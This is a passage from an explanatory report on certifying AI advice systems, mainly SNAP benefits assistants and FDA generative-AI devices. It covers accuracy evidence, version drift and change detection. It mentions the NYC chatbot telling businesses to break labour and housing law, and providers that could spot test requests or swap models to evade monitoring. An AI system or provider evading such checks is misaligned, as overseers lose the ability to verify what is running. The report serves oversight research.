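New York City released a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In 2024, reporters at the nonprofit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that businesses could break the law by following its advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes several of the errors. The chatbot told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and told shops that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

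New York City kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision but conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city corrected some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. That disclaimer left business owners to check the answers themselves, although they were using the chatbot because they did not know the rules.

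His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by February 4, more than two years after its release.

The reporters found serious errors in the chatbot's answers, but their questions do not give an error rate, because reporters look for failures. A few bad answers on basic subjects such as tips and the minimum wage would still have been enough for a certifier to refuse a certificate, and finding them did not take a large sample.

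#### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more measurements for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which built the assistant, describes two public pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app over four weeks.

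Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Subject specialists and automated tools score the answers, counting one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question, so the 90% figure does not mean that 10% of answers contained something false.

The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions it answered, it gave fully accurate answers to about 79% of the questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90). In the first pilot, people sometimes phrased questions in ways the assistant could not handle, so the developers let it ask for clarification. A test with neatly written questions would probably have missed this problem.

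The evidence about users is more limited. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to come from the app pilot's survey of 45 people, since 33 and 29 responses would give those percentages. With so few responses, the plausible range for the 73% is about 59% to 84%. Users' opinions of usefulness also don't establish accuracy, as the caseworkers' inability to judge their chatbots shows. The agency also ran 99 remote tests in which people each completed five timed tasks. This is the right kind of study for measuring how well people perform with the system, but the published findings include the time saved and not how many tasks people got right.

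The app's users gained access on March 26, 2026. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The post states that performance matched the recent pilot but gives no new score. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the agency monitors live conversations automatically and passes possible problems to human reviewers. Such monitoring is good at finding types of error that someone has anticipated. It is less likely to catch an answer that matches the guidance but doesn't fit circumstances the user never mentioned.

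#### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

Mistakes can be far more serious in asylum cases. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its policies on applicants' home countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, draws on ministers' replies and freedom of information requests. In the ministry's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed them from the trial. The ministry gave the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and its specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries between then and July.

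Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the plausible range for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%. The rate appears to be more than twice the pilot's, but the ministry has not published its marking form, so the two checks may have used different standards. Either rate is a serious concern because one missing fact could affect whether someone receives protection.

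The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and cannot use the tools in isolation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), it has also promised to publish updated evaluations. Human review is a safeguard if the caseworker reads the full interview. A caseworker who relies on the summary cannot notice what it omits, so omissions may be harder to catch than a wrong suggestion about SNAP, which appears on the screen. The ministry would have to measure how often caseworkers correct faulty summaries, as well as how often the summaries are faulty, to find out how well the safeguard works.

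### What field evidence adds and costs

Evidence from real use includes what people ask, in their own words, and what they decide afterwards. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the questions GOV.UK Chat could not interpret. It also covers the ordinary working conditions that the caseworker experiment left out, including time pressure and the option of asking a colleague.

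The first cost is the number of cases. Ruling out a rare error already takes thousands, and showing that a tool improves on current practice can take more, because the agency needs a comparison group. If p₁ is the error rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, an agency would need about 3,200 cases with the tool and 3,200 without. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 in each group. Both numbers rise if each caseworker handles many of the cases, since one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

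The second difficulty is finding out what the right answer was. A published medical case comes with a diagnosis, but the Government Digital Service can usually check only whether an answer matched the guidance, not whether the parent who asked about childcare support went on to receive that support. For an asylum claim, there may be no later event that shows who was right.

It is easier to test whether an AI system's test performance carries over to use in SNAP than in most fields, because government reviewers already check a sample of cases for errors. An agency could introduce an assistant in randomly chosen offices and use the same kind of review to compare their error rates with those of the other offices. It would need a separate survey to cover people who asked about SNAP but never applied.

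Such a trial takes time. The caseworker experiment ended in July 2025 and its results appeared in March 2026, even though it involved only 125 people and a simulated chatbot. Meanwhile, the Government Digital Service has built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to new models as they become available.

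## What happens to a certificate when the system changes?

A certifier tests a system over a few days or weeks, but an agency may rely on the certificate for years. In that time, almost everything that produced the test results can change without the agency knowing.

### What can change

In the table, the supplier is the company that provides the model, and the deployer is the agency or company that puts the whole system into use.

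| What changes | Example | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | A new release, further training, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | The supplier, and the deployer if the supplier announces it |
| Instructions and settings | A limit on the length of answers, or less reasoning before each answer | The deployer for its own, the supplier for any it adds |
| Tools and documents | A new edition of the Idaho manual in the collection the system searches | The deployer, if it controls the collection |
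| Hardware and serving software | A move to different chips | Usually only the company that runs the model |
| The law | New SNAP limits in October | Anyone who follows the rules |

A certifier usually sees less than the deployer, because it depends on the deployer's reports and its own tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that regulators assess a service once and then assume that the model behind it stays the same. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other software uses a model.) Suppliers may alter a model to block new kinds of misuse or to reduce computing costs. Some changes are unauthorised. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions three times on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third.

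### Improvement between releases

Propel tested the $10,000 question on 44 models released over about 18 months. Answers from the early 2024 models generally discouraged people from applying, as GPT-3.5's did, and often referred them to a local office. By mid-2024, answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned, but only vaguely, that some states had dropped the asset test, and they sometimes gave out-of-date federal limits. Those from the best 2025 models listed the states that still had limits, and some noted that Nebraska's limit was too high to matter here.

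This was only one question, and Propel used Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models it rated best, to help analyse the answers. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, since the practical message changed from "probably not" to "probably yes". Propel recommends repeating a test question as new models come out, because three or six months can make a significant difference. But newer models are not always better, as the scores on Public Benefits Bench show.

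### Declines in service

The best-known evidence of decline is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The researchers had told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, writing about 638 characters per answer. In June it did not follow the instruction, wrote about four characters per answer, and labeled almost every number composite (not prime). When the prompt left out the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less between March and June, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

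*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, objects that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version tested only primes. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so it had never really been able to do the task. The revised paper also included composite numbers, and the March version still did much better than the June version. The results are probably compatible, because the critics used only numbers with no factor below 30. More than half of the composites in the revised paper's range are even, which a model can tell from the last digit.

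The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 lost any mathematical ability. But an agency that had written and tested its instructions for the March version could still have received worse answers in June. Rewriting the instructions might have fixed this, but the agency would first have had to notice the problem.

A system's behaviour can also improve while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5's behaviour in conversations, run through the same API name in August and October 2025. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones about tenfold, and in October the balance was roughly the reverse. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change.

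Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that worsened its models' answers between August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a fault on one type of chip, could remove the most probable next fragment of text from consideration. All three bugs were in the hardware and software that ran the models, not in the models themselves. The effect also depended on the host, and on Amazon's cloud service the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

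The decline in spring 2026 affected Anthropic's own products, such as its programming assistant Claude Code, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. In March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from resumed sessions. In April, it added an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words. The first and third were changes to settings and instructions, which a certificate naming only the model would not cover.

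Anthropic's own tests missed both declines at first, but users noticed them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from heavy users on April 14, nine days before the company's explanation. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed that the new instructions had caused a 3% drop. Programmers notice when their code stops working, but a certifier of SNAP guidance could not count on users to notice errors, because a family wrongly told not to apply may never find out.

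### A better average with new errors

Suppose a certifier gives the same 1,000 SNAP cases to the old and new versions of an assistant. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version fails 40 cases that the old one got right, which are regressions, and passes 60 that the old one got wrong.

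Because both versions answered the same cases, the certifier can use a paired comparison called McNemar's test. It ignores the 900 cases on which the versions were both right or both wrong. If neither version were better overall, the remaining 100 should divide about evenly between regressions and improvements. The test statistic is

(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0.

A result at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the usual 5% limit. An exact calculation gives 5.7%, so the evidence that the new version is better is borderline. Treating the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of cases would have given about 12%, because that method ignores the pairing.

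Even clear proof of a better average would not be enough to make the update acceptable. Suppose that in 15 of the 40 regressions the new version tells eligible families not to apply, while most of the 60 improvements spare ineligible people a pointless application. The new version would make fewer errors but probably do more harm. Caseworkers may also have stopped checking answers on topics where the old version was reliable, so they could miss new errors there. A certifier should therefore set a separate limit on serious regressions and have a specialist read every one.

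Real updates produce regressions too. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. The table gives four of its results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Former successes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
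| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Harder mathematics | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice knowledge | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The two highest rates come from tests on which the old model was usually wrong, so luck may explain many of its correct answers. The school mathematics test is a closer match for a SNAP assistant that is right 90% of the time, because the old model got about 91% of it right. In the worked example, the rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

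To predict which answers an update would spoil, Sheng and Lu tried several indicators, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, but none was best for every task or update. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, this clearly raised accuracy once, left it unchanged once and lowered it slightly once. This approach also means paying to keep both models running.

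### Testing again

The most direct response to a system change is to repeat the certification test. Reusing the original cases lets the certifier compare the old and new versions of the system case by case, unless the test's maker has retired the test, as Vals AI did with the first version of Public Benefits Bench. The certifier also needs fresh cases, because the developer may have tuned the new system to the old ones. If the law has changed as well, specialists have to update the answer key, and both versions of the system need the current documents. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of the system update and the new rules.

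Some apparent regressions are only random variation, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends comparing a model with itself before looking for change. If the old SNAP assistant, run a second time, missed 25 of the 900 questions it had answered correctly, more than half of the 40 regressions could be random variation.

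Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose a retest on 300 cases finds 15 regressions and 15 improvements. The two scores are equal, but the 95% range for the true difference is about 3.6 percentage points either way, so the retest could easily miss a three-point decline.

The settings matter as much as the number of cases. In one experiment, Kaplan took a small model that can reason before it answers and trained it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and similar traits were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment tested traits, not expertise, but it is still relevant because operators often reduce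 reasoning to save money. A certifier should test a SNAP assistant at every setting the deployer plans to use.

When an AI judge marks the answers, an update to the judge can look like a change in the system being tested. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant passages were to search queries and compared the grades with people's. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with people fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A certifier should use the same judge before and after the system changes, or have the new judge mark the old answers again.

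### Fixing the version

A deployer can avoid many of these problems by using a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one. The certificate then applies to a model that should stay the same until the deployer chooses to update it.

Using a fixed version of a model has drawbacks. The supplier may retire the version before the certificate expires. In 2023, for example, OpenAI kept its fixed versions for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The deployer also misses later improvements, and the model's knowledge of the law stops at its training cutoff. Even a fixed version's behaviour can change, as Anthropic's 2025 bugs showed.

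### Checking that the model is the same

Since a deployer can't see a supplier's servers, researchers have developed ways to detect a change from outside. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one fragment of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest fragments. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages from two periods:

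S = (1 ÷ m) × Σ |average log probability before − average log probability after|.

The sum covers all m fragments that appeared in either period. To see whether S is unusually large, the test shuffles the results between the two periods many times and counts how often this alone produces a larger value.

In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. They contacted some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly.

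The method can help detect that a model has changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got better or worse. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs. A provider could also recognise the test request and answer it with the old model.

Other methods need only the text of a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares a service's answers with those from a reference version of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to use few enough requests for regular monitoring. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case of a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A legitimate change of settings shifts all the scores together,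 while a substitute model produces individual answers whose scores stand out.

A determined provider may still escape detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers can recognise test questions or mix answers from different models, and suggests using secure hardware to prove which model is running. Secure hardware requires the provider's cooperation, which a certifier could make a condition of the certificate. For most deployers, a quick automatic check that can trigger a full retest is more realistic, alongside separate checks of the documents and the law.

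### Changes approved in advance

A full retest for every correction would be slow and expensive. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act offers medical device makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their effects. According to the National Law Review, the manufacturer files the plan with its application to market the device. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

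Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an alarm for intensive care units that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If tests confirmed the improvement, the manufacturer could update the device and its label and inform users. Under guidance from August 2025, plans should also outline how often monitoring happens after a change, what triggers it and how the manufacturer would return to the earlier version, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Each new version also needs a new device identifier.

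A plan for a SNAP assistant could cover each October's new dollar limits and new editions of state manuals. The deployer would replace the documents, run the test cases that depend on them and a sample of the others, and restore the earlier system if any serious error appeared. With version numbers, an agency could later find out which version had advised a family. Replacing the model or adding advice on tax credits would need a new application unless the plan covered that change.

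The main drawback is the work of predicting changes and agreeing on tests before anyone knows exactly what the changes will be. A plan that is too vague in effect permits any change. The plan also works only if the certificate holder decides when to make a change.

### When the supplier makes the change

Many benefits assistants run on another company's model, so the company holding the certificate may not control the most important component. The same problem exists in medicine. Innolitics reports that question 24 of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is about changes that a model's supplier makes to a device. One option is to retest the modified device on the capabilities tested before approval and compare the results with the original ones.

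It is less clear what would trigger such a test. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under current rules, a change in a device's design triggers new testing after release. But generative AI can change continuously, or its performance can drift without any distinct modification. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for controlling devices after release may need new legal powers. The FDA's web page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves that question open. Katten, another law firm, adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

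Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their suppliers. A SNAP certifier could require the same terms, plus access to the old version until the retest is complete. The certificate should also name the company that hosts the model, since Anthropic's bugs affected some hosts far more than others.

A supplier can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about, such as a bug. In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This is affordable if a program can mark the answers, but someone has to keep paying for it. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company selling a certified assistant could easily afford that, but not a panel of specialists to mark the answers every night.

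If a supplier rejects all these terms, the certifier can issue a certificate that is valid for a shorter period, or decline to issue one. A deployer could also run an open model on its own servers, which gives it control of the parameters, hardware and software. It would then have to maintain the service itself and might have to accept a weaker model.

### When a certificate should expire

The simplest rule is an expiry date, which forces regular testing even if nobody has reported a change. SNAP certificates could expire every September 30, because the program's dollar limits change on October 1. But a certificate issued in October 2024 would still have been valid when Alaska dropped its asset limit in July 2025, and a supplier can change a model at any time.

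Expiry by version responds faster to changes. The certificate would list the model version, instructions, settings, tools, documents and host, and would lapse if any of them changed outside an approved plan. Changes that nobody announced or detected would still not trigger expiry. The rule could also discourage useful updates, since the holder might lose its certificate for correcting a misleading instruction.

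A change in the law can cause only part of a certificate to expire. If USDA's proposal to restrict broad-based eligibility takes effect, the answer to the $10,000 question could change in dozens of states at once, while the rules on who belongs to a household might stay the same. The assistant could keep answering questions about households while the certifier retested its advice on assets. For this to work, the certifier must record which test cases depend on which rule, and someone must watch for changes in every state the certificate covers.

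These methods work best together, with a fixed end date to catch changes that the other two miss. None of them should force an agency to keep using an outdated system just because it is certified. Suppose an agency had certified a mid-2024 model for three years. Retrieval could have corrected its old dollar limits, but the model might still have explained the differences between states too vaguely to encourage an eligible family to apply.

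At the error rates in the worked example, if the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, the old version gives 10,000 wrong answers and the new one 8,000, so each month of delay in switching means 2,000 more errors. But switching immediately would mean wrong answers to 4,000 questions a month that the old version would have answered correctly. The certifier can reduce both risks by running the new version in the background on real questions while users still see the old version's answers. If the old version is giving dangerous advice on a topic, the agency should send questions on that topic to its staff until the retest is finished.

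## How do licensing and certification proposals combine the evidence?

Medicine has the most detailed proposals for approving AI systems, partly because it already has two kinds of approval to copy. Regulators authorise medical devices, and medical boards license doctors. An AI system that discusses symptoms and recommends treatment resembles both a device and a doctor. The value of a certificate under any of these proposals would depend on what evidence it requires, who examines the system, what work it allows and what ends it.

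### The FDA's discussion paper

The fullest proposal is the discussion paper the FDA published on August 18, 2026. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that it does not set out what evidence future applications will need. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most of them do not use generative AI.

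Device testers have traditionally run software on a representative sample of its possible inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA acknowledging that a system that accepts any question may have too many possible inputs for this to be practical. The agency therefore looks to how medicine assesses clinicians. According to Innolitics, it reasons that an open-ended device can't be tested on every possible input, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet.

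That argument shows that exhaustive testing is impossible, but it doesn't show that a short exam is enough. An exam built around typical human misunderstandings can miss a model's stranger ones, as Mancoridis and colleagues warned. The FDA's proposal partly addresses this problem by testing many abilities separately and then checking the device in conditions closer to practice.

#### The risk grid

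The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA suggests rating on two scales: how independently a function acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the independence scale. The last column of the table adds a comparable function in SNAP.

| Position | Medical example | Comparable SNAP function |
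|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for future heart disease | Explaining what an asset limit is |
| Gives information that directs action | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care | Advising a family not to apply |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees | Drafting a denial for a caseworker to approve |
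| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Denying an application automatically |

A function that only gives information can still rank high on the scale of harm. Innolitics ranks advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice on adjusting an insulin dose high. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat is less risky than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

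The FDA would judge an output by what it does, regardless of how it is labeled. Hall Render reports that an output can direct a patient without using words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. New York City's disclaimer on its business chatbot had the same weakness, because it did not change what the chatbot told employers they could do. The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts can move on to giving instructions.

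Tools for patients may rank as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to treating them as riskier by default. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, thinks that how the output leads to a medical decision matters more. A tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose tonight. But in the Oxford experiment, people using chatbots did far worse than the same chatbots did alone, which is a reason for extra caution with tools for the public.

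The grid does not yet determine how much evidence a developer needs. Covington points out that the FDA has not described the scrutiny it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The Chamber adds that manufacturers may place similar devices in different parts of the grid unless the FDA publishes objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if requirements jump at each line on the grid, companies will design products around the lines instead of the actual risk.

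#### Ten elements of competence

Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might test before a device reaches patients, a process the agency calls benchmarking. Three elements cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover whether performance holds up across conditions and groups, and one covers the ability to carry out tasks. The SNAP examples in the table illustrate how a benefits certifier could adapt these elements.

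| Element | What a medical test would look for | SNAP example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Escalation that is too late, too rare or too frequent | Spots a household that may qualify for emergency benefits |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper questions | Declines to plan an immigration case but still answers questions about benefits |
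| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Explains that Maria's household could be decided either way |
| Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | Knows or finds Idaho's asset limit |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and conclusions reached too early | Asks which state the person with $10,000 lives in |
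| Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Queries a rent of $12,000 a month |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion | Explains an overpayment letter simply |
| Consistency | Stable answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations | Gives the same advice when savings come up late in a story |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy | Is as accurate in Spanish as in English |
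| Carrying out tasks | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, stopping before irreversible steps | Waits for approval before closing a case |

Refusing too often and sending too many people to emergency care both count as failures. A system therefore cannot pass by declining every difficult question, as it could on a simple safety test.

Each device would be assessed only on the elements relevant to its use and risk. The manufacturer would fix the methods, marking rubrics and pass marks in advance, and the experts marking the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics reports that the same would apply if an AI system did the marking. The law firm Arnold & Porter adds that the FDA is considering whether outside organisations could run parts of the assessment or maintain the test data. The manufacturer would still be responsible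 for producing the evidence, and the FDA would decide whether it was sufficient.

Innolitics welcomes the prospect of shared tests because reviewers could then compare scores from different manufacturers. A shared test would also give manufacturers a reason to tune their products to its questions. The FDA lists contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions as problems with public benchmarks, so a shared test would probably need private questions that change regularly.

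#### How good is good enough?

The FDA suggests judging open-ended answers against either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the standard of an average clinician would fit with liability for harm, or whether it would satisfy patients.

A median also depends on the conditions in which people work. If the standard for a SNAP assistant came from the CalFresh control group, who could not look anything up, an assistant that was wrong half the time would pass. Comparing the assistant with caseworkers who can consult their manuals and colleagues would be fairer, but the certifier would still need an absolute limit on serious errors.

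Lenz raises a more basic objection, that pass marks should follow from a definition of what the device has to do. The FDA has not explained how a manufacturer should write that definition for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks settling this should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. She also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for what device makers already call verification and validation.

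#### Five ways to confirm performance

Because a device can do well on tests and still fail in a clinic, the FDA would also require evidence from more realistic conditions. It lists five approaches, in what Innolitics describes as rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes information from past patients, with some synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
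2. In a shadow deployment, it runs alongside live care, but its outputs do not affect that care.
3. In standardised interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge its handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from the device.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow what happens when people use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

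The order is less useful for judging what each approach can prove. A shadow deployment shows how the device handles live cases, but not whether a clinician would accept a wrong suggestion, because its suggestions never reach anyone who could act on them. Trained actors may describe their symptoms more completely than real patients do. For an advisory tool, a prospective study is the only approach on the list that directly measures what people decide with the tool's help.

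The FDA does not expect every device to need such a study. It also accepts that some of these designs may be too small to support conventional conclusions about effectiveness, and asks how to set sample sizes. For rare errors, the samples would need to be in the thousands.

#### Testing the finished product

The FDA, as quoted by Eglovitch, states that the assessment would cover "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", so a developer could not rely on tests of the foundation model alone. Manufacturers that built products on the same model would each have to prove that their own instructions, documents and safeguards worked, although a confidential master file could spare them from each describing the model.

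The FDA cleared a device called UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational AI system built around a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician. Configuring the system around a protocol leaves less for the language model to decide, so there is less to test. A SNAP assistant could have the same design, with a language model interviewing the applicant and an ordinary program calculating the benefit.

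#### Less proof before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for declines in performance. Supervisory AI agents might do some of this monitoring, though Hall Render notes that someone would have to evaluate those agents too. The FDA links the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting AI medical products to market faster.

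Innolitics strongly supports the exchange and has advocated it since 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Manufacturers could also earn revenue before paying for most of the evidence. Innolitics and its clients would benefit from a lighter process, but its argument about unforeseen failures is sound, as GOV.UK Chat's first pilot showed.

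The protection that monitoring gives depends on how quickly it finds a serious fault. Suppose an approved system has 20,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, or 100 a month. Reviewers who read 200 random conversations each month would find one such error on average, but in any given month the chance of finding none would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Targeted review of risky conversations would help, but only with errors that someone had anticipated.

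Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. Earlier guidance allowed evidence gathered after approval to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

### What the comments dispute

More than 500 comments on how the FDA should regulate generative AI in medical technology had arrived by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device once doctors are using it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing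 that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

That argument is convincing for faults in the model or its instructions, which a hospital cannot see or repair, but less so for faults that depend on local use. If a clinic connects a tool to an outdated list of medicines, for example, the clinic is the first who could notice. A workable division would make the developer responsible for tests and repairs, and the clinic responsible for its own data and for reporting problems.

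The Chamber objects mainly to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks for a stated use, without implying that a system has general or human-like competence. Yet the tasks it proposes, such as gathering information, choosing treatment options and recognising when to escalate, overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements. The disagreement is mainly about what a manufacturer could claim after its system passes. The Chamber's caution here is justified, because a certificate for "competence in cardiology" or "competence in SNAP" would invite people to rely on the system for tasks that nobody had tested.

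The Chamber also does not want the grid to become a new classification system that automatically decides how a device reaches the market. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license people to practise medicine, so a device that practises medicine could fall under both federal and state regulators.

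These divisions predate the paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval routes. When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, MedTech Dive found a similar split. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements.

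### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

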